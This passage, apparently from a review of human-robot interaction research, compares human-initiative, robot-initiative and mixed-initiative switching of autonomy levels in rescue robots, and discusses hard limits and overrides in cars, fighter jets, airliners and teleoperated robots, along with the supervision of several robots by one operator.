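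To choose α and the threshold, Chiou and colleagues replayed the recorded human-initiative runs from their 2016 maze experiment through the software. For many pairs of values, they compared the switches the software would have made with the operators' actual switches. A pair scored worse the further apart in time the switches were, with an extra penalty for every switch more than five seconds from the operator's nearest one. The procedure favours values that imitate the operators, whether or not the operators switched at good moments.

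In a small pilot experiment, this version switched so often that Chiou and colleagues judged it intrusive, impractical and too sensitive to drops in performance. The tuning may have contributed to this sensitivity. Operators also switch out of habit or because they expect trouble, and software that measures only speed can match those switches only by reacting to small delays.

The threshold also did not account for what the operator was trying to do. An operator backing a robot out of a corner moves it away from the destination, which produces a large error. A switch at that moment would interrupt the manoeuvre.

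The second version used fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to several categories. An error of 0.07 m/s, for example, counts as "medium" to a degree of 0.67 and as "large" to a degree of 0.25. The software changed the level only if the error's degree of "large" was higher than its degree of "medium" and the robot was not reversing.

On the published curves, "large" outweighs "medium" from about 0.074 m/s. In the stuck-robot example, this delays the switch by only two readings, from the 20th to the 22nd, so the exception for reversing was probably the more important change.

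Neither version compares the robot and the operator as drivers. The software assumes that whichever one is not driving can solve the problem, and that the operator is willing to hand over or accept control. If smoke kept both drivers from seeing, the software would switch control back and forth without any benefit.

### The switcher in the maze

For their first full experiment, Chiou and colleagues brought back 16 of the 24 people from the 2016 study and gave them the same simulated maze, sensor noise and card task. Each person did one run under robot-initiative control and one under mixed-initiative control, and the order varied. Whenever the software changed the level of autonomy, the operator heard an aircraft engine-failure alarm and a synthetic voice that named the new level, and saw a message on the screen. The figures for human-initiative control come from the same people's runs seven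 months earlier.

| Average per person | Human-initiative | Robot-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish, in seconds | 418.5 | 392.3 | 374.2 |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Time for one series of cards, in seconds | 40.0 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Errors in one series of cards | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| NASA-TLX | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Switches of level | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

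All three finishing times differed significantly from each other (p < 0.01). Human-initiative control was also the slowest for the cards and was the most demanding. The differences in collisions and card errors were not significant.

Chiou and colleagues conclude that, in this maze, the software was at least as good as the operators at deciding when to switch. The seven-month gap makes this hard to accept as it stands. When the participants came back, they had already driven the maze in three modes and practised the cards, so learning may explain part of the improvement. The researchers point out that practice at switching could not have helped in the robot-initiative runs, because only the software could switch. But participants could still have become better at driving or faster at the cards.

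The software also had an advantage in this maze because the team had tuned it on recordings made there, including earlier runs by the same people. Testing software on the data used to tune it tends to overstate how well it performs.

The comparison between robot-initiative and mixed control is fairer, since neither mode had the benefit of seven months. When both the operators and the software could switch, operators finished 18 seconds sooner but found the run slightly more demanding (p = 0.05). The software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches under mixed control. Earlier practice at switching may have helped the operators, but these results are still evidence that they contributed something the software lacked.

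People who switched often under human-initiative control also did so under mixed control, when the software could switch too (correlation 0.85). Some of these switches were probably unnecessary, since the robot-initiative runs needed only about three. How often people switched under mixed control was not clearly related to how well they performed.

Several participants trusted the software to take over if they ignored the driving. One said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". This trust let them work on the cards while the robot was in the maze, but it could become complacency in a damaged building, because the operator would be relying on the software both to drive and to detect when its own driving had failed.

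### The switcher in a real building

The second experiment used a real robot on one floor of a university building. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, drove it from a separate location under teleoperation, human-initiative control and mixed-initiative control. The researchers varied the order of the three modes so that practice would affect each equally.

The robot had to visit three places in turn. At each, the operator had to find a victim and a hazard sign and memorise where they were. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. When the robot left each place, the operator drew the findings and the robot's path on a paper floor plan, much as rescue teams ask real operators to do.

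The difficulties were messier than in the maze. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed the entrance to an office. Shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and a weak wireless signal in one office delayed commands and camera images.

| Average per person | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative | Teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish, in seconds | 327.9 | 349.5 | 366.3 |
| Collisions | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
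| Time to complete the floor plan, in seconds | 54.0 | 54.8 | 60.3 |
| Errors on the floor plan | 0.83 | 1.50 | 1.42 |
| NASA-TLX | 25.9 | 29.9 | 38.9 |
| Switches of level | 9.1 | 15.1 | – |

Human-initiative control was significantly faster than teleoperation (p < 0.01) and less demanding (p < 0.05). Finishing times with mixed control did not differ significantly from those with either other mode. The experiment doesn't prove that the software slowed people down, though with only 12 people it could easily have missed a real difference of 22 seconds between human-initiative and mixed control. The advantage mixed control had in the maze did not reappear in this experiment, which had no seven-month gap and used a building the software had not been tuned for.

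### The conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues blame the weaker result mainly on the operator and the software repeatedly reversing each other's switches, which they call the conflict for control. Some participants drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, while others struggled to get past the box. The software still measured progress along the planned route, so it registered a delay and gave control to the robot. The operator hadn't finished, so they took control back. The software could not switch again for a couple of seconds after each change, but the disagreements lasted longer than that.

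The number of switches fits this account. There were 15.1 switches per run under mixed control, six more than under human-initiative control. The software made 3.4 of the 15.1 and the operators about 11.7, which is 2.6 more than when only they could switch. That is roughly the increase one would expect if the operators undid most of the software's switches.

Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer (correlation 0.68). The conflict may have slowed people down, or the software may have switched more often for people who were already slow. Many participants said they generally trusted the software but felt unable to drive freely. Others thought it redundant because switching by hand was easy enough.

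The operator had the better reason at the hazard sign, because the purpose of the trip was to read the signs. The software had the map and the destination but no information about that purpose. It is harder to say who was right at the narrowed entrance, where the operator may have needed help but the robot's planner also had trouble finding a way through.

Chiou and colleagues suggest that future software should infer where the operator wants to go, explain its switches, and negotiate instead of taking control. An operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could then refuse to hand over control. Refusing still takes some attention, which a distracted operator lacks.

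A simpler rule would stop the software from taking over while the operator is moving the joystick. This would have prevented the conflict over the sign, but it would also have withheld help from people in the 2016 experiment who collided because they steered by hand while answering the cards. Software that measures only movement cannot always distinguish an operator who has a good reason to steer from one who should have let go of the joystick.

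Ramesh and colleagues tried to avoid conflicts by switching before trouble started. Their software divides the robot's route into stretches and predicts the robot's "health" in each, a single number that combines several signs of how well the robot is functioning. It then picks the level of autonomy *a* with the highest value of

H(F, a),

where F is the set of hazards in the stretch and H is the expected health. If laser noise would harm autonomous driving more than manual driving, for example, the software gives the operator control as the robot enters the noisy stretch.

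Fifteen people drove a simulated robot with this software and with the Birmingham switcher, and the researchers analysed data from 14 of them. Participants knew that they and the software had equal authority, and said "conflict" whenever they disagreed with a switch. An experimenter also counted how often they reversed one of the software's switches within two seconds.

| Average per person | Birmingham switcher | Predictive software |
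|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Conflicts reported by the operator | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Time to finish, in seconds | 170.9 | 177.8 |
| Share of the run driven by hand | 36% | 45% |
| Time per answer in a second task, in seconds | 7.9 | 10.4 |

The predictive software caused significantly fewer conflicts by both measures, but it did not make the runs significantly faster. Participants took longer to answer in the second task, probably because they spent more of the run driving. Nine of the 14 preferred the predictive software and one preferred the Birmingham switcher.

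The researchers had told the predictive software which kind of hazard each stretch contained, which gave it a large advantage. In an unknown building, it would first have to recognise the hazards. The experiment also had no human-initiative runs, so it can't show whether people did better with either kind of software than they would have done by switching the autonomy level themselves.

Fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean better switches either. Operators might stop objecting because they can no longer tell when the software is wrong, which would not make the robot any safer. The participant who preferred the Birmingham switcher said it "makes silly mistakes which are easier to identify and correct", while the predictive software might make "smarter mistakes that are harder to detect".

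### Comparisons in other tasks

Hardin and Goodrich compared all three arrangements in their wilderness search. Each participant supervised 200 simulated robots looking for five missing people. Under robot-initiative control, the robots chose where and how closely to search, and the supervisor only sorted the objects they found. Under human-initiative control, only the supervisor could change the robots' responsibilities. Under mixed control, the supervisor could redirect the robots, but robots that finished an area chose the next one themselves.

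In a first experiment with 12 people, the arrangements did not differ significantly on the most important measures. For a second experiment, with 18 people, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the robots and halved their chance of detecting an object. They acknowledge that these changes made the supervisor's guidance more important.

Mixed control then did best, with an estimated 57% probability of finding a missing person. Human-initiative control came second on this measure and tied with mixed control on the number of people found. Robot-initiative control came last on both, although its robots covered almost 90% of the ground, compared with 63% under mixed control. The robots under robot-initiative control spread out evenly when they should have concentrated on the places where people were most likely to be.

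Under human-initiative control, the robots stood idle 18% of the time because supervisors had given them nothing to do. Supervisors also tended to send robots to distant areas when other robots were closer. Mixed control made up for some of this, because robots the supervisor had forgotten kept searching. Hardin and Goodrich conclude that mixed control works if people and robots have different strengths, the robots can make progress without waiting, and the supervisor can quickly see and change what they are doing.

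In *I call shotgun!*, Bruemmer, Boring and colleagues (2004) tested over 100 novices with a search robot. The novices did better when the robot drove with their support than when they drove with the robot's support. Those who concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions did best. These results favour autonomy as the usual setting for novices, but they don't show who should be able to change the setting.

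Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, studied people who monitored gauges, managed resources and tracked a target in a set of flight tasks. In one experiment EEG signals switched the tracking between automatic and manual, and in another the participants switched it themselves.

Participants who switched for themselves reported a higher workload, were less aware of the gauge settings, and managed resources less well than those with the EEG system. This is direct evidence that choosing takes attention away from other work. However, the comparison is between two experiments, and knowing what a gauge reads is only the most basic part of situation awareness.

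In a longer experiment on a simulated process-control task, by contrast, none of three ways of triggering switches had a clear advantage in performance. Thirty-six people trained for three hours and then worked for four, partly in loud noise. Events triggered the switches for one group, poor performance triggered them for another, and the third group chose for themselves. People who chose for themselves managed the system more actively and were more self-confident, while those with the performance trigger reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety.

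Gombolay and others varied who assigned the jobs in an industrial assembly task. As Chiou and colleagues describe the experiment, either the person assigned every job, the person picked their own jobs and software assigned the rest, or software assigned every job. The arrangement was chosen at the start, so the experiment concerns planning work. A rescue operator instead has to notice halfway through a task that the plan has stopped working.

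### Why the results disagree

The experimental results are more consistent on the operator's contribution than on the robot's. Letting the operator as well as the robot set the level of autonomy improved performance in the maze and in the second wilderness search. Ramesh and colleagues cite a third case, a space teleoperation experiment by Li and others in which mixed control outperformed robot-initiative control.

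Letting the robot as well as the operator switch the level of autonomy had less consistent effects. It seemed to help in the maze, though learning and tuning may explain part of the gain. In the wilderness search, it raised the estimated probability of success but not the number of people found. In the university building, it brought no measurable benefit.

One reason for the difference is that the software's goal described the task more completely in the maze than in the university building. In the maze, the operator only had to reach the end of a known path, so falling behind the planner's speed was nearly always a sign of trouble. In the building, operators sometimes had good reasons to stop or turn aside. Most rescue work is more like the building. An operator who hears a voice behind a wall, for example, should abandon the planned route.

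Workload also varied with the trigger. It was lower with the EEG trigger than with switching by hand, but higher with the performance trigger in the process-control experiment. This may be because a performance trigger acts when people are already struggling, and then gives them a change of task to deal with as well. In the maze, however, a performance trigger lowered workload. Under robot-initiative control, the Birmingham software switched only about three times per run, and participants found its help useful.

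Differences in training also make the results hard to compare. Novices did better with the robot in the lead, while people with three hours of training did about equally well under each arrangement. Training should improve an operator's choices but not affect a fixed trigger, so testing people on their first day with a robot may underestimate how well human-initiative control can work. However, neither study varied the amount of training, and the two used entirely different tasks.

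The case for letting a robot switch its own level of autonomy is clearest when the operator can't switch at all, but neither Birmingham experiment tested this. Chiou and colleagues mention a lost connection and an operator who is suddenly incapacitated. If thick concrete cuts off a robot that only its operator can switch to autonomy, the robot stays where it is. If the software can also switch, the robot could drive back to the last place with a signal. This wouldn't override anyone, so it couldn't cause a conflict for control, provided the software gave control back to the operator once the connection returned.

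## Limits the operator cannot change

Designers can let the operator choose the level of autonomy but rule out some choices before the job begins. For example, a rescue operator might switch freely between joystick control and autonomous driving, while the robot never exceeds walking pace near people in either mode. This kind of hard limit restricts the robot's behaviour or the available settings, and the operator can't change it during the task. To enforce it, the software only has to detect one condition, without determining whether the operator or the robot would drive better.

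The table gives an example of each of five common bounds. The operator can cancel the last two, so they aren't strictly hard limits.

| Bound | What triggers it | What it does | Can the operator override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked level (Ford's hands-free driving mode) | The car is not on a mapped highway | Makes the hands-free mode unavailable | No, but the driver can always steer by hand |
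| Speed cap (factory robot arm) | A person selects the manual mode for working beside the arm | Holds the arm to 250 mm per second | Only by leaving that mode |
| Exclusion zone (remote ground robot) | A command would take the robot into a forbidden area | Rejects the command or stops the robot | Depends on the design |
| Minimum-risk stop (car with automated lane keeping) | The driver doesn't respond to a request to take over | Slows the car to a halt | Yes, by taking the wheel |
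| Automatic rescue (F-16 fighter) | The aircraft is about to hit the ground | Rolls the aircraft upright and climbs | Yes |

The safety of a minimum-risk stop depends on where the machine stops. In early 2024, two Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary cars in highway lanes, and three people died. A robot that stops halfway up a staircase may also be in a dangerous place.

### Autopilot on the wrong roads

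In May 2016, a Tesla Model S in Florida hit a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. The car was running Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. According to Bloomberg (2017), the road was divided but had occasional intersections, and Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot in those conditions. Apart from that warning, nothing prevented the driver from turning it on.

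The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigated the Tempe crash, objected to this arrangement. Its chairman said that "system safeguards were lacking" (Reuters, 2017). The Board asked six carmakers to add safeguards to keep partial automation from running in conditions it was not designed for. After a later fatal crash, it called for an evaluation of Autopilot's ability to operate outside its intended conditions. CollisionWeek (2020) lists the recommendations.

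The Florida driver chose a level of autonomy that didn't suit the road and then failed to supervise it. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. A lock that prevented Autopilot from running on unsuitable roads would have stopped him from choosing that level there, but it wouldn't have made him supervise the car on a road where Autopilot was allowed.

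Tesla later added more warnings and checks rather than a lock. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars for a software update. According to AgriNews (2023), the update included more prominent alerts and extra checks on whether drivers were using the steering function outside controlled-access roads, which have ramps instead of junctions.

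Four months later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update and the agency's own preliminary tests. It adds that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could readily reverse that part. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure how many drivers leave all of it on.

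In August 2025, a Miami jury considered the same question and awarded $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot went through an intersection and killed a young woman. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), one of the main arguments against the company was that it had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. A judge upheld the award in February 2026, and Tesla was expected to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

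### What a lock leaves out

Ford built limits into its BlueCruise system, which allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, and only up to 80 mph. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), its report on two crashes in 2024, the NTSB calls the road restriction beneficial because it doesn't rely on drivers to obey a manual.

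Both crashes nevertheless happened on roads where the lock allowed hands-free driving. The drivers were distracted, and the cars were travelling at 74.7 and 72.4 mph. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles it has never detected moving, because it might otherwise mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake unnecessarily. At night and at that speed, the separate emergency braking system would probably not have detected the stationary car with enough confidence to brake. The danger came from the combination of speed, darkness and a stationary car, which the lock's check of the road type did not cover.

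Drivers could still change other settings. They could turn emergency braking off while BlueCruise was running, though neither of these drivers had. They could also leave the function that adjusts speed to the posted limit off, or set it to allow 20 mph over the limit. The Philadelphia driver was doing about 72 mph in a roadworks zone with a limit of 45. Even with that function on, she could have set it to allow 65.

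A fixed limit on one level of autonomy can also move people to a level with looser limits. If a Ford driver accelerates past 80 mph, the car switches from the hands-free mode to one that requires hands on the wheel. That mode works on most roads with clear lane markings and allows cruising speeds of up to 113 mph. The 113 mph limit played no part in the crashes, but the NTSB calls it "clearly excessive". Limits on the road, the speed and the emergency brake would protect people better if designers set them together for each level.

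In April 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) urged Ford to make emergency braking compulsory while BlueCruise is in use and to tighten the system's speed tolerance. It also urged the US Department of Transportation to publish guidelines that include maximum speeds for automation, having found no comprehensive federal guidelines for cars of this kind. The Board can only make recommendations. The regulator has three open investigations into BlueCruise and has promised to review the recommendations, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Ford said that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes but that it would seriously consider the recommendations, according to WardsAuto.

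A limit on visibility is harder to enforce than a limit on road type. A map and a satellite position are enough to tell whether a car is on a suitable road, but they don't reveal fog. In March 2026, NHTSA stepped up an investigation of Tesla's newer self-driving software over nine crashes in fog, glare and similar conditions. The cameras had missed hazards, and the software had not quickly alerted the drivers to take over, according to the Associated Press in *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). The inquiry could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, though Tesla has told the regulator that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes. To enforce a visibility limit, a car has to detect when its cameras can't see well enough, which is hardest if it has nothing else to check them against.

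### Pulling up at the last moment

The strongest case for letting a machine take control by itself comes from fighter aircraft. A pilot can pass out when a hard turn drains blood from the head, or can lose track of which way is up. A working aircraft can then fly into the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, three quarters of deaths in the F-16 happen this way.

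The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) runs in the background throughout the flight, predicting the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now and comparing that path with a stored terrain map. If the predicted path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard, then returns control to the pilot.

The height that a recovery needs is roughly

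h = v·t·sin γ + r(1 − cos γ), with r = v² / ((n − 1)g).

Here v is the speed, γ is the dive angle, t is the time the aircraft takes to roll upright, and r is the radius of the pull-out. The pull is n times the force of gravity, and g is 9.81 m/s². In a dive at 250 m/s and 50 degrees, with 1.5 seconds to roll and a pull of 5 g, the aircraft loses about 290 m during the roll and 570 m during the pull-out, or 860 m in all. From that height, it would hit the ground in 4.5 seconds if it kept diving.

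A system that warned the pilot and waited two seconds for a response would have to start about 380 m higher. It would warn pilots during many low dives they had under control, and they might learn to ignore it or turn it off. A system that acts by itself can wait longer, so it interferes less. This fits the Air Force's requirement, cited by Air Combat Command, that Auto GCAS activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

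The rescue works without any action from the pilot, but Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it. The override is useful if the terrain map or the aircraft's estimated position is wrong. An unconscious pilot, who needs the rescue most, can't override it, but a disoriented pilot who is convinced they are flying level still could.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from flying a working F-16 into the ground. If so, it would prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

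These counts assume that the pilot would otherwise have died. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a 2016 case where that is hard to doubt, because video from the cockpit display shows the aircraft recovering while its pilot was unconscious. The assumption is less certain for a pilot who was awake and might have pulled up a second later. The counts also leave out needless activations, which a full assessment would weigh against the saves.

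The Autoland system can fly a small civil aircraft to a runway and land it, and a pilot who is well enough can switch it off. It made its first real emergency landing in Colorado after the pilots reported that the cabin had lost pressure, according to AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026). The system reportedly activated itself. Lack of oxygen impairs people's judgement before they notice it, so pilots in a depressurised cabin are poor judges of whether they need help.

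### One sensor on the 737 MAX

In Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, an automatic intervention caused the danger. The aircraft's large engines sit far forward on the wing and tend to lift the nose when it is already high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too large while the pilots flew by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

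The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but on each flight the flight-control software MCAS used only one. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it again with a switch on his control column. Each time he released the switch, MCAS activated again five seconds later. He countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

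Pilots could permanently override MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser's electric motor. The crew on the same aircraft's previous flight did this and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had to identify the symptom without knowing the cause. On earlier 737s, pilots could also stop the stabiliser from pushing the nose down by pulling the column back, but MCAS bypassed that cutout, so this familiar remedy no longer worked.

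Knowing about the override was not enough either. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the procedure for cutting power to the stabiliser motor. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew with the same kind of fault cut the power, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by its hand wheel. They apparently restored the power to use the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

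The NTSB concluded in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of its assumptions about pilots were too easy. The pilots in those tests faced only an unexpected movement of the stabiliser. A real sensor fault also made the column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to sort out several apparent problems at once.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It now acts only once each time the angle gets too large, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

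### Firm and soft limits in airliners

Other limits on airliners, called flight-envelope protection, guard against stalling, banking too steeply or overstressing the aircraft. Airbus makes these limits firm. In an A320 whose computers are working normally, a pilot who holds the stick all the way over can't bank beyond 67 degrees, and one who pulls it all the way back can't exceed 2.5 g. The Boeing 777 has soft limits, which the pilot can override. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel gets heavier and pushes back, but the pilot can continue by applying more force.

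A firm limit helps a pilot who has to act fast. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can immediately pull the stick all the way back and the computers will find the steepest climb the wing can sustain, while a Boeing pilot has to find that point by feel.

Supporters of soft limits point to emergencies that designers didn't foresee. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and the crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the A320's limit. The aircraft was damaged but landed safely. This shows that a wing can survive more than a firm limit permits, though firm limits might have kept the aircraft from entering the dive.

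Firm limits depend on sensors as much as MCAS did. The A321 has three angle-of-attack sensors and ignores one that disagrees with the other two. On a Lufthansa flight from Bilbao in November 2014, two of them froze in the same position, and the computers rejected the one that still worked. The angle-of-attack protection then lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots stopped the descent by holding the stick well back. After consulting the airline's engineers, they switched off one of the air-data computers, which disabled the protection.

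The pilots could therefore override even Airbus's firm limit, but they had to know which computer to switch off. They had time to find out because they had started at 31,000 feet, whereas the Lion Air crew never got above about 6,000. Pilots can override Boeing's soft limits just by pushing harder, even before they understand the fault. An override meant for emergencies should not require the operator to diagnose the fault first.

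### Four questions for a limit

The aviation cases suggest four questions about any automatic intervention. How reliable is its sensing? How much time would a person have to deal with the danger? How costly is a false activation? Can the operator reverse it in time? A simple inequality combines them. An intervention does more good than harm if

p·(1 − h)·L > (1 − p)·(1 − u)·F.

When the trigger fires, the danger is real with probability p, and the operator would deal with a real danger in time with probability h. A real danger that nobody deals with in time causes harm L. A false activation that nobody reverses causes harm F, and the operator reverses a false activation with probability u.

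With invented values of p = 0.9, h = 0.1 and L = 1,000 for a system like Auto GCAS, the left side is 810. A false activation usually causes only an unwanted climb, so F might be 10, which makes the right side at most 1. With these values, the intervention is worthwhile even if the pilot can never reverse it.

p is much lower for a system like the original MCAS. Airliners rarely fly at angles near a stall, so broken sensors will cause a large share of activations. If p = 0.01, h = 0.9 and both kinds of failure have a harm of 1,000, the left side is 1. The intervention is then worthwhile only if crews reverse about 999 in every 1,000 false activations. A second sensor helps more than better training here because it prevents most false activations.

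The inequality leaves out the effect of a limit on behaviour. Drivers who rely on automatic braking may watch the road less, which lowers h. It also leaves out the chance that an operator will cancel a correct intervention, which is a drawback of making a limit easier to override.

### When a remote robot should refuse a command

*Tele-Traversability*, a survey by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) of how remote robots judge terrain, describes safeguarded teleoperation. The operator drives a ground robot, and the robot uses its own sensors to check whether each command is safe before it moves. If a command would lead to a collision or tip the robot over, the robot rejects it or stops. Unlike in shared control, the robot doesn't infer the operator's intent or look for another route.

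Robots and operators miss different things. The operator sees the ground through a delayed, narrow camera image, while the robot may detect the first signs of slipping from vibrations in its chassis. But software that judges terrain by its shape can mistake a bush, which a person would recognise at once, for a solid obstacle.

Feng and colleagues do not make clear whether the operator should be able to force a rejected command through. They call the safety boundaries "non-overridable" but also write that the operator's power to override depends on the implementation and the task. Their paper is a survey without experiments, so it offers no evidence on which choice works better.

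They do propose a way to measure how often the two will clash over borderline terrain:

A = max(0, 1 − |τ_h − τ_r| / Δτ).

τ_h is the threshold at which the operator would refuse to drive, τ_r is the robot's threshold, and Δτ is the range used for scaling. If the operator accepts slopes of up to 25 degrees, the robot rejects anything above 20, and the range is 20 degrees, A is 0.75. The score measures agreement rather than safety. If the robot actually tips over at 18 degrees, both thresholds are wrong, and raising A to 1 wouldn't help.

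Most refusals are easy to justify by the four questions. The operator may have only a second or two before the robot tips, and a wrong refusal usually loses only time, since the operator can look again and choose another way. But if staying put is dangerous, because the floor is giving way or a fire is approaching, a robot that refuses to drive through a bush would be lost to a false alarm. The operator therefore needs a quick way to override the refusal.

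Whether the operator can override a limit should also depend on whom the limit protects. If a refusal protects only the robot, the operator may have good reason to overrule it. An operator who has found a survivor on the far side of a steep pile of rubble might accept a one-in-three chance of losing the robot to get them water. The robot can use its sensors to estimate the chance of tipping over, but the operator has to judge whether reaching the survivor is worth the risk. A second button press, with the estimated risk on the screen, would confirm the override.

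If a rescue robot's force sensor is reliable, the cap on how hard the robot may push should stay in place at every level of autonomy, because it protects the survivor. An operator who can't see a hand under the dust has no better information than the sensor provides, and if the robot crushes the hand, nobody can undo the injury.

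## One operator supervising several robots

An operator with one rescue robot can watch its screen, decide that it needs help and take the joystick. An operator with ten robots has the same authority over each but can look closely at only one at a time. While they steer that robot around a hole, the other nine stay at the level of autonomy the operator last chose, even if it no longer suits their situation.

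### Neglect time and interaction time

Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably unattended. Interaction time is how long each intervention takes, including the time the operator needs to work out what the robot is doing. Together they give the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can look after:

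fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a robot works for 60 s unattended and each intervention takes 15 s. The operator can help four other robots before the first one needs attention again, so the fan-out is five. If the operator also spends 5 s choosing an autonomy level at every intervention, each intervention takes 20 s and the fan-out falls to four.

Choosing the level therefore reduces the number of robots the operator can supervise from five to four, unless a better level lets each robot work alone for longer. In this example, raising the neglect time from 60 s to 80 s would bring the number back to five, because 80/20 + 1 = 5.

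The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the operator never rests and that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. In practice, sometimes two robots will need help at once and sometimes none will. The table shows the effect if both times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions) and the robots run into trouble independently.

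| Robots | Working unaided (15 s per intervention) | Average wait for help | Working unaided (20 s per intervention) | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 7 s | 2.0 | 12 s |
| 5 | 3.2 | 19 s | 2.7 | 32 s |
| 10 | 4.0 | 76 s | 3.0 | 120 s |

With five robots and perfect timing, four would be working while the operator helped the fifth. With random timing, an average of 3.2 are working. Adding five more robots raises that average by less than one, because about half of the ten are waiting in a queue. The queue also magnifies the delay from choosing a level. If choosing adds 5 s to each intervention, each of five robots waits about 14 s longer.

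A single problem can stop several robots at once. If smoke or a radio fault stops all ten, the last one waits 135 s for help, even if each intervention takes only 15 s. That wait is dangerous for any robot that can't safely stay where it is.

### Experiments with several vehicles

The number of vehicles one person can handle depends heavily on the task. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found that an experienced military operator could supervise up to 15 simulated aircraft, checking that they were working properly, but could manage the missions and cameras of only three.

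Better displays helped with the checking. Five operators first checked the readings of five aircraft against a paper checklist, which took five minutes per aircraft. The researchers then changed the screen to mark abnormal values and show all the aircraft at once. A check now took two minutes, and operators noticed most faults early, after about five seconds on average, even with ten aircraft. They were no faster at finding the source of a fault. The same five people did every test, so practice may explain part of the gain.

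Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested whether software could free some of the operator's attention. Participants supervised one simulated aircraft and one ground vehicle in five-minute missions. They identified targets for the aircraft, told the ground vehicle how to proceed whenever it stopped, and answered radio messages. They also had to press a key when they noticed a unit's icon move on the map.

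In a first experiment, 16 people worked without automation. They noticed 35% of the icon movements that happened while they were identifying targets, but only 13% of those that happened just as the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed for attention. A robot's request for help can evidently make an operator miss something elsewhere.

A second experiment, also with 16 people, added software that identified the aircraft's targets. In the static condition, the software turned on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it turned on at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements so far. The first two rows of the table cover the second half of each mission.

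| | No automation | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation were significantly better than none on all three measures, and adaptive automation was significantly better than static automation on all but the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues credit this advantage to adaptive automation's sensitivity to each person's needs. That explanation is hard to accept because the software came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, including all those with the higher workload, so participants got almost the same help at the same time in both conditions. The experiment is good evidence that taking a task away from a busy operator improves awareness, but it only weakly supports letting a trigger decide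 when to do so. It also had no condition in which participants could turn on the software themselves.

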